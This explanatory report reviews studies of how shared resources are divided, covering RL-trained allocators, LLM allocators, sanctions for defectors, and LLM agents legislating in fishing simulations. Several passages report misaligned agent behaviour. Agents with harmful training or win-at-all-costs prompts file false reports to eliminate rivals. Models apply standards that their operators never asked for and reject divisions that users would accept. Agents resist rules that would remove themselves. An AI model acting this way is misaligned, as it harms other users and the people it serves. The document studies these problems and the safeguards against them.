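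The choice of rule also affects how much there will be to divide next time. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested this with people. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had groups of four play an online game with a shared pool of 200 units, which they presented as flowers in a field. Each round had three steps:

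1. An allocator divided the pool among the players.
2. Each player chose how much of their share to give back and kept the rest as earnings.
3. What the players gave back grew by 40% and refilled the pool, up to 200.

The pool stays the same size if everyone gives back about 71% of their share, because 0.714 × 1.4 ≈ 1. From a full pool, each player then receives 50 and keeps about 14 every round. Each player can earn more immediately by keeping more, but the pool shrinks if everyone does.

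The simple allocators mixed equal shares with shares in proportion to what players had given back. If R is the size of the pool, a player's share is

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (what the player gave back last round / what all four gave back)

The weight w is 1 for equal division and 0 for proportional division. In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each of four allocators: equal, proportional, a half-and-half mixture, and one that the researchers had trained. Games lasted up to 40 rounds, but the players did not know the limit. Their bonus depended on their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so they had no reason to wait until the end to act selfishly.

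| Allocator | Total earnings | Gini coefficient of earnings | Lasted 40 rounds with at least one player | Lasted 40 rounds with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (w = 1) | Lowest | About 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | Low | About 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional (w = 0) | Highest of the simple rules | Just under 0.4 | 60% | 0% |
| Trained allocator | About 150% above proportional | Just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

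The last figure is uncertain. Koster and colleagues write that 65% of games lasted and that 55% "of these" still had all four players, which would be 36% of all games. But they may well mean 55% of all 40 games, which is exactly 22, because 55% of the 26 games that lasted is not a whole number.

Equal division usually led to a quick collapse. A player who gave back nothing received as much in the next round as the players who had refilled the pool, so players gave less and the pool ran out. Earnings were fairly equal only because they were all low.

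Proportional division failed in a different way. A player who gave back nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to give back and were out of the game for good. Typically several players dropped out early. Sometimes only one was left, and that player looked after the pool because all of it was now theirs. This preserves the resource, but most of the group loses access to it.

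### How the trained allocator learned

Training an allocator by trial and error takes far more games than people will sit through, so Koster and colleagues trained theirs on simulated players:

1. They collected 537 games in which people played under various simple rules and early prototypes.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people. Each network saw the current shares, what everyone had given back in the last round and the size of the pool, and predicted how much one player would give back. The networks had a memory, so earlier rounds could affect the prediction.
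3. The allocator played game after game with four of these simulated players. Reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase the total that the four earned over 40 rounds. It got no reward for equality.
4. The researchers chose the version that did best in simulation and tested it on new people.

The simulated players' results closely matched those of the people in the first experiment. The researchers also used the simulated players to try much longer games. The pool lasted 271 rounds on average with the trained allocator, 105 with proportional division and 32 with equal division. The trained allocator's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 251 rounds.

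The trained allocator divided the pool more equally when it was full and favoured generous players when it was low. Like proportional division, it shut out players who gave back too little, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then made them a fairly generous offer, so they had something to give back. The short exclusion still penalises selfishness, and the later offer keeps one bad decision from shutting a player out permanently.

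### A rule simple enough to explain

A neural network's decisions are hard to explain to the people who have to live with them. Koster and colleagues therefore looked for a formula that did much the same. They kept the mixture of equal and proportional shares but made the weight on equality depend on the size of the pool:

w = (R/200)²²

The exponent is 22 because that value gave the simulated players the highest earnings. With an exponent this high, the division is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. Suppose in the last round players A, B and C gave back 40%, 30% and 30% of the total, and D gave back nothing.

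| Size of pool | Weight on equality | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.324 | 66.8 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 15.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 0.1 |

With 190 units to divide, for example, each of the four players gets an equal part of 0.324 × 190/4, or 15.4 units. A, B and C share the other 128.5 units in proportion to what they gave.

When the pool is below about 169, D is effectively shut out, because players could only give back whole units and D has less than one. D can take part again once the others have refilled the pool. If the pool starts at 150 and they give back 80% of what they receive, it grows to 168 and then to 188, where D gets about 12 units after missing two rounds.

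In a second experiment, again with 40 groups per allocator, this simple rule and the trained allocator both produced higher earnings than proportional division, and neither clearly beat the other. The simple rule divided earnings the most equally of the three. The researchers then trained a new allocator on the larger set of games they now had and compared it with the simple rule in 80 groups each. The new allocator produced higher earnings but more inequality.

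The players nevertheless preferred the simple rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they would rather have played with it again. The instructions may partly explain this. Players with the simple rule read that everyone would get some flowers when there were many, and that the most generous would get more when there were few. Players with the trained allocator read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. This difference in explanation is realistic, since nobody can give a short and accurate account of what the network does, but it means the ratings don't show that people would dislike the network's divisions if they understood them.

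A fourth experiment tested whether the results depended on players' inexperience. Groups played three games in a row, either with the new trained allocator or under proportional division. The proportional-division groups were also told that the pool would last if everyone kept 29%. Earnings rose from the first game to the third with the allocator and fell under proportional division. Telling people the sustainable amount was evidently not enough to make them stick to it when proportional division still drove players out.

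Unlike in most common pools, the allocator in the game acts first by handing out all the shares, and the players only decide how much to return. On the lake, this would mean giving each fisher a strict quota and letting him leave part of it in the water. Nobody in the game can take more than the allocator gives them, so the results apply to an allocator that controls access, as a computing service does, and much less to fishers who can go out and catch more. The allocator also sees exactly what each player gives back. The participants all came from the UK and the USA, started in the same position, and played for small sums of money. A short exclusion costs such a player a few pence, but it could be disastrous for a household whose water supply stops.

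### When pools overlap

Many resources consist of small local pools that share some of their users. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to such networks, but only in simulation. Each of 50 individuals has a pool that it shares with its direct neighbours, so someone with many neighbours belongs to many pools. Each individual either contributes or doesn't, and tends to copy neighbours who earn more. Anyone whose resources fall below a minimum cannot contribute.

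The two simple rules failed much as they had with people. Under equal division, hardly anyone was contributing by the end and the resources ran out. Under proportional division, about half the individuals contributed, and the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.65. With a trained planner, nearly everyone contributed and the coefficient was about 0.3 in tests of 200 steps on networks with a few well-connected hubs.

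Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with simpler rules and tested both the planner and the rules for 20,000 steps on new networks. The planner's results got worse over time on two of the four types of network, but one simpler rule held up on all four. In pools centred on people with few neighbours, this rule keeps more for the person at the centre. It also rewards mid-range contributions and shares more equally around hubs when resources there are plentiful. Inequality under this rule was about as low as it would be if everyone contributed and each pool were shared equally.

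These results come from a model in which the researchers chose how individuals copy each other and when poverty stops them from contributing, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave. But they do cast doubt on whether shares generally become more equal as the pool fills up, as they do under the formula (R/200)²². In the network study, the simpler rules also produced more equal shares in some places where resources were low, because people who had become too poor could no longer contribute. An allocator that punishes people when resources are low therefore has to avoid leaving them too poor to contribute.

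### How language models divide scarce goods

People could ask a language model to divide the catch fairly instead of using a formula, but tests of this give mixed results. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models to divide a few goods among people who valued them differently. Human participants often chose the division that left everyone about equally well off, but the models rarely did when they had to work out a division themselves. When given a list of options, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked the most equal one, so the models may have differed from humans partly because they had trouble finding that division.

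In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models make a longer series of decisions. Each model assigned tasks one by one to 12 recipients of unequal ability, and a task counted as a benefit to whoever received it. Giving most tasks to the most able recipients raised the return but made the division less fair. Each model's score was the return multiplied by (1 − the Gini coefficient).

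| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Simple rule: one of the recipients with the best record | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour efficiency over equality, but their results also suggest that most models divide resources poorly. The models accepted a lot of inequality but achieved barely half the return of the simple efficient rule, and only five of the 20 scored better than random choice. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, there is little reason to have a language model improvise a division when a one-line rule can do it.

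Models can also apply standards that nobody asked for. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose whose requests for a paywalled article or an unpublished dataset to grant. GPT, Gemini and Claude strongly favoured people from low-income countries, while the smaller models Gemma and Llama favoured people from the Global North regardless of income. An allocator built on one of these models might divide resources by need or by region without its operator knowing.

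Models and people also differ on how much past behaviour should count. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) describes two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. In the human study it uses for comparison, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Models with step-by-step reasoning did so in 9.4% of cases, and models without it in 24.7%. Nearly all the models favoured deciding at random, although they held the patient who had damaged his health about as responsible for his behaviour as people did.

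Many ethicists would agree with the models about the kidney. But a fisher who takes too much leaves less for everyone, whereas a patient's drinking doesn't change how many kidneys there are. If a model showed the same reluctance with a shared stock, it would divide the stock much like the equal allocator in the flower game, under which only 5% of the pools lasted. Nobody seems to have tested whether models distinguish between the two cases.

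Agents can also use equal division to avoid finding out what each party needs. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over resources for projects with different requirements. Both models asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds, about 6% of the total, ended with a worse joint result than the pair could have had. This was not the pairs' main problem, but an equal split is easy to mistake for a fair one when nobody has asked about needs.

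A user's agent has to judge proposed divisions rather than make them, and *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that models were stricter than people when judging shares. Models and 150 people answered the same questions about treasure divided among four pirates. When shown all four shares, people accepted 86% of shares worth nearly a quarter of the total value or more, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, accepted 19%. Models insisted much more strongly than people on getting a share they valued at least as much as anyone else's. They also took most swaps that benefited both sides, which people often passed up. Most models never gave up anything to help another pirate, though a fair number of people did.

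An agent with such strict standards could block an agreement on the lake that its user would gladly accept. It would do better to ask the user beforehand what they would settle for. How a model judges a share also depends on the wording of the question. When Han and colleagues asked models whether a share was acceptable, they usually compared it with an equal share or with what the others got, but when asked whether they wanted to swap, they mostly considered their own gain. An operator who wants the catch divided by a particular rule should therefore name the rule, let an ordinary program do the arithmetic, and use the language model to explain the result and receive objections.

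## Defectors: who counts as one and how to respond

Under any rule for sharing a resource, some users will take more than their share. A defector is a user or agent that knowingly takes more than the group's rule allows or gives back less than it requires. A fisher who empties an open-access lake does great harm but isn't a defector, because there is no rule to break. A defector also has to know it is breaking the rule, so GPT-4o-mini wasn't defecting when it overfished in the first month of Curvo and colleagues' simulation, before the agents had discussed any limit.

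A fisher who lands 14 tons when the limit is 10 may have faulty scales. If so, he should make up for the extra four tons, but he doesn't deserve a penalty. If he discovers the fault and keeps quiet about it, he becomes a defector from that moment.

A fisher who takes more than the limit may have an urgent need, such as a hospital bill. If he knew the limit, he has defected unless the rule allows for emergencies. A good rule does, much as Valencia's farmers gave water to the crops in most need during a severe drought. Since an AI agent can easily invent an emergency, the group should look at what the agent does as well as what it says. A fisher who reports the catch the same day and offers to fish less later is probably telling the truth.

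A fisher may think that his limit of 10 tons is too low. If he argues for a higher limit but keeps to 10 tons in the meantime, he is not a defector. If he catches 14 tons in protest, he is a defector even if the limit was too low, because the others held back on the understanding that he would too. But when many users openly break the same rule, the group should check whether the rule is sound before it punishes anyone.

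A meter shows the same 14 tons whatever the motive for taking too much. With an AI agent, it is also unclear who knew about the excess, because the user may have ordered it or the agent may have taken it without telling the user. An allocator can avoid much of this difficulty by separating restitution, which means returning the excess to the stock, from punishment. The amount of fish to return is the same whatever the motive, so motive matters only for any additional penalty.

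### Why half of the accused may be innocent

Suppose an allocator serves 1,000 users, 20 of whom are defectors. Its detector flags 95% of the defectors but also 2% of the honest users.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 defectors | 19 | 1 |
| 980 honest users | 19.6 | 960.4 |

About 51% of the flagged users are innocent. The detector is fairly accurate, but honest users outnumber defectors 49 to 1, so even a small error rate produces about as many false alarms as correct flags.

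False alarms add up over time. If the detector runs once a month and errs at random, an honest user has a 21.5% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.98¹²). An allocator that expelled users at the first flag would lose about 211 honest users a year along with the 20 defectors.

If a second check is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, it would flag 18 of the 19 defectors again but only 0.4 of the 19.6 honest users, so about 2% of the users flagged twice would be innocent. The errors need to be independent because a second reading from the same faulty meter would repeat the mistake.

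### Agents that accuse their rivals

Users can also make false accusations on purpose. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report one another for breaking rules. Half the agents in each group were meant to be good and half bad. Some of the bad agents had extra training on harmful material unrelated to the task, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Others were told to win at all costs, in some versions with hints or orders to use reports as a weapon. The agents competed in social media marketing, as rival chatbots, and in a fishery with 4 to 20 boats. At first, any report permanently removed its target.

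In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents with harmful training filed many false reports without being trained or told to, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt think they did this out of self-interest, since removing an overfisher protects an agent's own future catch. Agents told to win at all costs accused others indiscriminately, and most of the fishers were removed within three rounds.

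The researchers then tried several safeguards. In the simplest, a small language model checked each report and removed the accused only if it found a clear violation. A harsher version also removed any reporter whose report failed the check. Two others gave each reporter a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of reports that passed the check and f the number that failed. A new reporter scores 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check. After one false report the score is 1/2, so the next accusation triggers a check only if someone else supports it. An agent can still keep a usable score by mixing true reports with false ones. The last safeguard prevents this by replacing f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so that each false report counts for more than the one before. With k = 3, a new reporter's score falls to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after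 two.

The table gives results for the fishery. A score of 1 means a safeguard removed rule-breakers no faster than everyone else, and higher scores are better.

| What happens after a report | Agents with harmful training | Agents told to win at all costs | Agents told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accused is out | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| A model checks the report | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
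| The same, and false reporters are out | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
| Reliability score | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Reliability score with rising penalties | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents with orders to abuse the system, but it also removes agents for honest mistakes. Against chatbots with harmful training it scored 0.72, worse than removing agents at random. The score with rising penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and bad agent, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect. Groups in which half the members are bad are a severe test, but none of the bad agents tried to fool the checking model, as a clever one might.

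An allocator that meters withdrawals has better evidence than a rival's accusation. When one agent reports another, the allocator can check the meter records before taking any action against the accused.

### Talk and fines among people

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared talk and fines as ways for people to restrain each other. Ostrom (1999), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives figures for this series of experiments. In the version with the strongest temptation, eight players each had 25 tokens a round to divide between a safe investment paying 5 cents a token and a common pool. When the group put X tokens into the pool, each of them paid

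23 − X/4 cents

The group does best with 36 tokens in the pool, each paying 14 cents. Players who think only of themselves put in 64, and each token then pays 7 cents. The table shows what groups gained from the pool beyond the safe investment, as a share of the most they could have gained. Selfish players are predicted to get about 40%.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum gain | After subtracting fees and fines |
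|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Fine each other | 39% | Improvement wiped out |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a limit and on their own fines | 93% | – |

Fines without talk weren't worth the money they cost. A player paid 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents, and some players who were fined retaliated against people who had invested very little, suspecting they had imposed the fine. Talk was free and worked better, even though players saw only the group's total investment and couldn't tell who had cheated. A remark like "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to get the culprit to comply again, though players still broke their promises 13% of the time.

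Four of six groups wrote their own agreement, and they broke it only 4% of the time. The two that reached no agreement got 56% of the maximum and had a defection rate of 42%. Some of that difference may come from the people, since a group that can agree on fines is probably more cooperative to begin with. Reason magazine describes a later commons experiment that also suggests that talk is the main cause of success. Groups that could talk only during the first half harvested 856 tokens in total, compared with 743 under the next best arrangement. Their harvest barely fell in the second half, when they could neither talk nor punish.

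Retaliation can make fines useless. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied this retaliation in a game that Teo (2026) later gave to language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Four players get 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the giver loses 0.6 while the group gains 0.6 overall. After each round, players can pay to reduce someone else's earnings.

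Punishment can greatly increase contributions in this game. Teo puts the average human contribution in the last round at 3 tokens without punishment and about 15 with it. But Herrmann and colleagues found that in some societies people often punished those who had given the most, apparently because free riders were retaliating against their punishers. Where this is common, punishment no longer deters free riding. An allocator that lets users fine each other should therefore at least block fines against users who have kept to the limit.

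### Why punishment does little to language models

Talk is less reliable when an agent is set on taking more. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months before adding a greedy newcomer. The newcomer didn't know what the others had agreed, so its first large catch was not yet defection, though it would be defecting if it continued after they explained the limit. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, or from eight surviving runs in 15 to five, which could be partly luck. The average agent's total also fell, from 66 units to 35, and inequality rose, with the Gini coefficient going from about 0.06 to 0.28. In one successful run, the newcomer took a lot in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it.

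In Teo's study of six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, letting agents fine each other lowered last-round contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Three of the six sizes punished high contributions more than low ones, and only the largest clearly did the opposite. Agents that had just been punished were no more likely to punish in the next round, so revenge doesn't explain the pattern. Calling the punishment a fee or a deduction made no consistent difference.

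Another of Teo's findings may explain the failure. People in this game usually give less over the rounds as they see others free-riding, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly, even when they were told which round was the last. A fine deters only someone who expects to be fined again for the same behavior, and these agents seem to have barely adjusted to what happened to them.

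*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this, concluding that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation. Its evidence for punishment comes from groups of ten simple rule-based programs sharing a stock that grows logistically. When the researchers switched punishment off after 15 rounds, the programs depleted the stock faster. The programs copy others that have earned more. A fine lowers an overfisher's earnings, so fewer programs copy it, and restraint spreads without any program having to understand why it was fined.

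Gupta and colleagues also ran the simulation with language models, which could punish but did not copy strategies mechanically. To find out what kept these groups going, they varied whether members could see how well others were doing and whether they could vote on a common rule. Groups that could do neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all versions. Groups that started out selfish and could vote but not see how others were doing lasted 38.2. The researchers never ran the language models without punishment, so their study doesn't show whether punishment helped.

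The two studies are therefore compatible. Punishment works when it leads offenders or their potential imitators to change their behavior. People learn from a fine, and among the rule-based programs, successful strategies spread. An AI agent might respond if its developer retrained it on the results or its user switched to another agent after losing money, but neither happens within ten rounds. Teo's models are also small by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may adjust better, though better reasoning doesn't guarantee it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, agents chose each round whether to join a group with sanctions, and the study's summary describes defection and instability mainly among the reasoning models.

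### Returning the catch before the fish breed

A response that repairs the stock directly can work even if the offender learns nothing. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested one in a fishing simulation. A single greedy outsider emptied the stock within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent it. When a majority of agents could vote to return the outsider's whole catch to the pool immediately, results improved 2.7 to 4.3 times across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well. Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider by talking to it.

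The lake example shows why it matters to respond quickly. One fisher takes 30 tons from a full lake of 100 tons, while the other four take 10 each. That leaves 30 tons, which grow to 60 by the next month. If all five try to take the same amounts again, a total of 70 tons, they empty the lake.

| When the fisher returns his catch of 30 tons | Next month's stock |
|---|---|
| Before the fish breed | 2 × (30 + 30) = 120, capped at 100 |
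| After the fish breed | 2 × 30 + 30 = 90 |
| Never | 60 |

He had a right to 10 of the 30 tons he took. If he returns the other 20 before the fish breed, the lake will hold 50 tons, exactly enough to fill it again. Taking back his 10 as well would not make the refilled lake any fuller, so it would only be a penalty. A month later, returning 20 tons is no longer enough, because the lake is then 40 tons short.

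Expelling the fisher stops him from taking more, but the lake still starts the next month with 60 tons instead of 100. That is probably why expulsion did worse in the experiment.

A fisher who takes too much can usually repay only by giving up later catches, because real fish are dead by the time anyone counts them. To refill the lake from 60 tons, the group can catch just 10 tons in the second month. If he takes nothing, the other four get 2.5 tons each, which is 7.5 tons less than their usual share. If he stays off the lake for three more months, they can take 12.5 tons each and make up the loss. He therefore gives up four months of fishing, or 40 tons, to repay an excess of 20 tons, because the missing fish would have doubled. An allocator that controls access can avoid this by refusing to hand out more than the limit. A computing service should do the same, since nobody can give back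 an hour of processor time.

Restitution alone is a weak deterrent. A defector who has to return only the excess when caught loses nothing by trying. Let q be the chance of detection, E the excess and P an additional penalty. His expected gain is

(1 − q) × E − q × P

If an agent takes an excess of 20 tons and has a 95% chance of being caught, a penalty of slightly more than 1 ton, on top of losing the excess, makes cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance is 50%, the penalty must exceed 20 tons. Taking the whole catch, as in the experiment, adds a penalty of 10 tons, which is enough if the chance of detection is above two thirds. Better metering therefore lets a group use much milder penalties, which also do less harm to agents wrongly accused.

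### Starting small, and when to exclude

Graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's design principles, start with a light penalty and become heavier if the offence is repeated or serious. They also suit an imperfect detector. If its mistakes are independent from month to month, about 17 of the 20 defectors will be flagged three months in a row, while an honest user has a 0.02³ chance of this, or 8 in a million. A first flag is weak evidence of guilt and justifies little more than a question, but a third in a row justifies a real penalty.

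The responses differ both in what they do for the stock and in what they cost a user whom the detector has flagged by mistake:

| Response | Effect on the stock | Loss to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for an explanation | None, unless the user changes course | A little time |
| Small fine | None, unless it deters | The fine, until someone refunds it |
| Immediate return of the excess | Repairs the damage | The disputed amount, which the group can make up later |
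| One month's exclusion | Prevents further damage for a month | 10 tons |
| Permanent exclusion | Prevents further damage by this user | 10 tons every month from then on |

Escalating warnings alone would be too slow for the fisher who takes 30 tons, since the lake may be empty by his second offence. The allocator should therefore require restitution from the start and increase only the penalty for repeat offences. Restitution restores the fish stock even if the first penalty is only a warning.

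Temporary exclusion makes sense when an agent keeps taking too much and the allocator can't recover the excess. The exclusion should have a fixed end and a way for the agent to regain access, like the short exclusions used by Koster and colleagues' trained allocator. Permanent exclusion achieves little more unless the agent is certain to reoffend, and it gives an agent with nothing left to lose a reason to return under another name.

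A company can start a new copy of an AI agent within seconds, and a copy without memory of earlier sessions won't know that it has already had two warnings. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for knowledge bases that many AI agents maintain together. Under these rules, each agent's sanction status is public, so the agent and its operator can look it up. Suspending privileges limits the damage even when an agent doesn't respond to deterrence. If an agent is broken, its operator can have it quarantined, repair it and let it resume. At the higher levels of sanction, the system notifies the operator, who can change how the agent behaves. On a shared fishing lake, the record of offences should likewise follow the fisher or company behind the agent. Otherwise, they could start a new copy with no record every month.

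### What an allocator may do on its own authority

A committee that meets once a month can't return fish before they breed. But an allocator that acts immediately will often act against innocent people. The sensible division is to let it act alone where the step is small, somebody can reverse it, and it follows from a meter reading and a published rule. It could then:

- refuse a withdrawal above the limit
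- ask the user for an explanation
- hold or return the disputed excess
- deduct what a user owes from later shares, provided that the user keeps enough for basic needs
- pause an agent that is taking far too much, for a short fixed time, and notify its operator.

None of these steps requires judging anyone's motive. Some will still hurt people who did nothing wrong, so the group should compensate users for mistaken holds. Everyone benefits from fast enforcement, so it would be unfair to make users with faulty meters bear the losses from its mistakes.

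A person should decide anything that depends on motive or is hard to undo. This includes penalties beyond restitution, disputed emergencies, long or permanent exclusion, and any cut that would leave someone without enough to live on. It also includes cases in which many users break the same rule, since the rule itself may be wrong. The allocator can gather the readings and recommend a decision, but the person needs enough time and information to judge each recommendation and, if necessary, reject it.

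An accused user needs to see the evidence, answer it and appeal to somebody who has no stake in the case. An appeal to the same AI that made the decision offers less protection, because the AI will probably read the same data the same way. Decisions should also come quickly. Valencia's water court sits every week, so a farmer doesn't lose a season waiting for a ruling. A pause should end automatically unless a person extends it. Otherwise a backlog of appeals could turn a three-day pause into a permanent exclusion that nobody decided on.

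One objection is that human review is slow and expensive. With 1,000 users, the detector described above produces about 39 flags a month, which one person can handle. With a million users, it produces about 38,600. At that scale, people can review serious sanctions, appeals, and a random sample of everything else. If there are too few reviewers even for that, the allocator should drop serious sanctions and rely on hard limits and restitution, which don't require proof of intent.

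Writing the procedure into a model's instructions may also help. When Rehm told voting agents that removal requires a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, their approval of removing a peer fell by 28 percentage points in a case that met none of these conditions. But instructions are weaker protection than technical limits, and an allocator that should never expel anyone permanently is safer without the ability to do so.

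If a user's agent sees another boat overfishing, it should report what it has measured and how sure it is, without exaggerating to get rid of a competitor. If someone accuses its user, it should check the records before it argues. If it finds that it has taken too much by mistake, it should tell its user and offer to return the excess straight away.

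## Shortage: when the resource cannot meet everyone's minimum need

A shortage can happen even when every user keeps to the rule. There is a shortage when the sustainable yield is smaller than the users' combined minimum needs. A user's minimum need is the amount below which they come to serious harm, for example because a family goes hungry or a clinic loses power.

Suppose the lake shrinks until it can hold only 56 tons. Its yield falls to 28 tons a month, while the five fishers need 7 tons each, or 35 in all. If they divide the yield equally, each gets 5.6 tons and all five fall short, although the yield could meet the needs of four. If they catch 35 tons a month instead, the lake drops to 42 tons the next month and 14 the month after, which is enough for only two.

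The harm done by equal division depends on what happens to users who get less than their minimum. If everyone can survive a hungry month on 5.6 tons, equal shares spread the hardship fairly, but if anything under 7 tons is useless to them, equal shares waste the whole catch. An allocator therefore has to know both how much each user needs and how long they can manage on less.

High demand alone is not a shortage in this sense. For example, the households that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated drained their reserve, even though a small cut in use would have saved it.

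### Agents that write their own laws

Rehm built GovSim-SelfGovern to find out what language models do when restraint is not enough. It adds a legislature to the simulated lake:

1. Five agents fish. An agent that catches less than 7 tons makes up the difference from its savings. If it can't, it starves and is out of the game for good.
2. The agents discuss the situation and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can change catch limits, fines, savings and a common treasury, and it can remove agents.
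3. The simulator tries each law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic rule, for instance by creating fish out of nothing, its author gets two chances to repair it.
4. The agents vote after reading a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects.
5. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

Rehm tested eight models, two each from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families. Each model played five runs per condition, so each figure below comes from 40 runs. All five agents in a run were copies of the same model. Survival is "intact" if the run lasts 12 rounds and no agent starves.

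| Condition | Size the lake shrinks to | Yield at that size (need: 35) | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 (no change) | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Rehm concludes that self-government helps when fish are plentiful. The gain is nine runs out of 40. Taken alone, it has a p-value of 0.035, meaning that if laws made no difference, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 29. But Rehm ran six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.211, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The improvement may be real, but 40 runs aren't enough to establish it.

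Under duress, the agents could all have survived by saving the surplus from the early rounds, which was just enough to cover the later deficit as the lake gradually shrank. They managed this in only two of 40 runs, with or without laws.

### Why the agents voted down removal

When the lake can feed only four agents, one way to save the rest is for someone to leave. Across the three conditions, 16.9% of the agents' 2,171 proposals would have removed an agent named in the preview. Only 1.6% of these removal proposals passed, compared with 35.4% of proposals for catch limits.

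Self-interest explains part of this. Almost all the removal laws targeted whoever had caught the least or joined last rather than naming an agent, so the agents that wrote them often learned only from the preview whom they would remove. Under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, agents voted for their own law 66% of the time when it would remove others and 19% of the time when it would remove them.

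Yet agents who would have been safe mostly voted no as well. Under fatal scarcity, 118 proposals named victims. The named agents voted for these proposals 6% of the time, and the spared agents only 18% of the time. Some of that resistance may have been good judgement, since 91 of the 118 proposals would have removed at least two agents, and removing one is enough when the lake is full. But overfishing had often left the lake less than full, and by then removing one agent would not have been enough.

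### The same law with the victim out of sight

Removal laws did better when they applied only to some future crisis. To test whether the delay made the difference, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and asked the models to vote on different versions of it. The law cuts everyone's catch when the stock falls below a threshold, then removes any agent that can't reach 7 tons. With a high threshold, the law takes effect at once and the preview shows which agent would be removed. With a threshold of 10 tons, the law does not take effect yet, so the preview shows no effect.

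Voters approved the immediate version 8% of the time and the deferred version 55% of the time. Two thirds of those voting on the deferred version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it. Showing voters the full program instead of a summary lowered approval to 4% for the immediate version and 35% for the deferred version, which still left a large gap.

The two versions differ in both timing and naming, so Rehm ran a further test to separate them:

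| | Victim named | Victim not named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal takes effect now | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| Removal waits for a crisis | 33.0% | 55.0% |

Postponing the removal raised approval much more than leaving out the victim's name. Naming the victim mattered mainly when the victim was the voter. It cut approval of a postponed removal by 38.6 percentage points in that case, and by 5.5 points when the victim was someone else.

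Deferring the choice of victim can be fairer, because people who settle an emergency rule before they know whom it will hit have less reason to bend it in their own favour. In this test, however, the voters could have identified the victim, because the ballot listed every agent's last catch and only one was below 7 tons. They were agreeing to sacrifice a particular agent without having to check which one. A group that wants the benefit of deciding early should use a rule that leaves the victim undetermined, such as a lottery, and should say plainly that somebody will lose.

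### How a short note changes who volunteers

In another test, the models voted on a law that would remove one agent from a lake of 56 tons. Rehm varied only a short note at the top of the instructions. Without a note, agents approved their own removal in 34% of votes. This rose to 91% with a note that praised sacrifice for the community and fell to 2.5% with a note telling the agent to put its own survival first.

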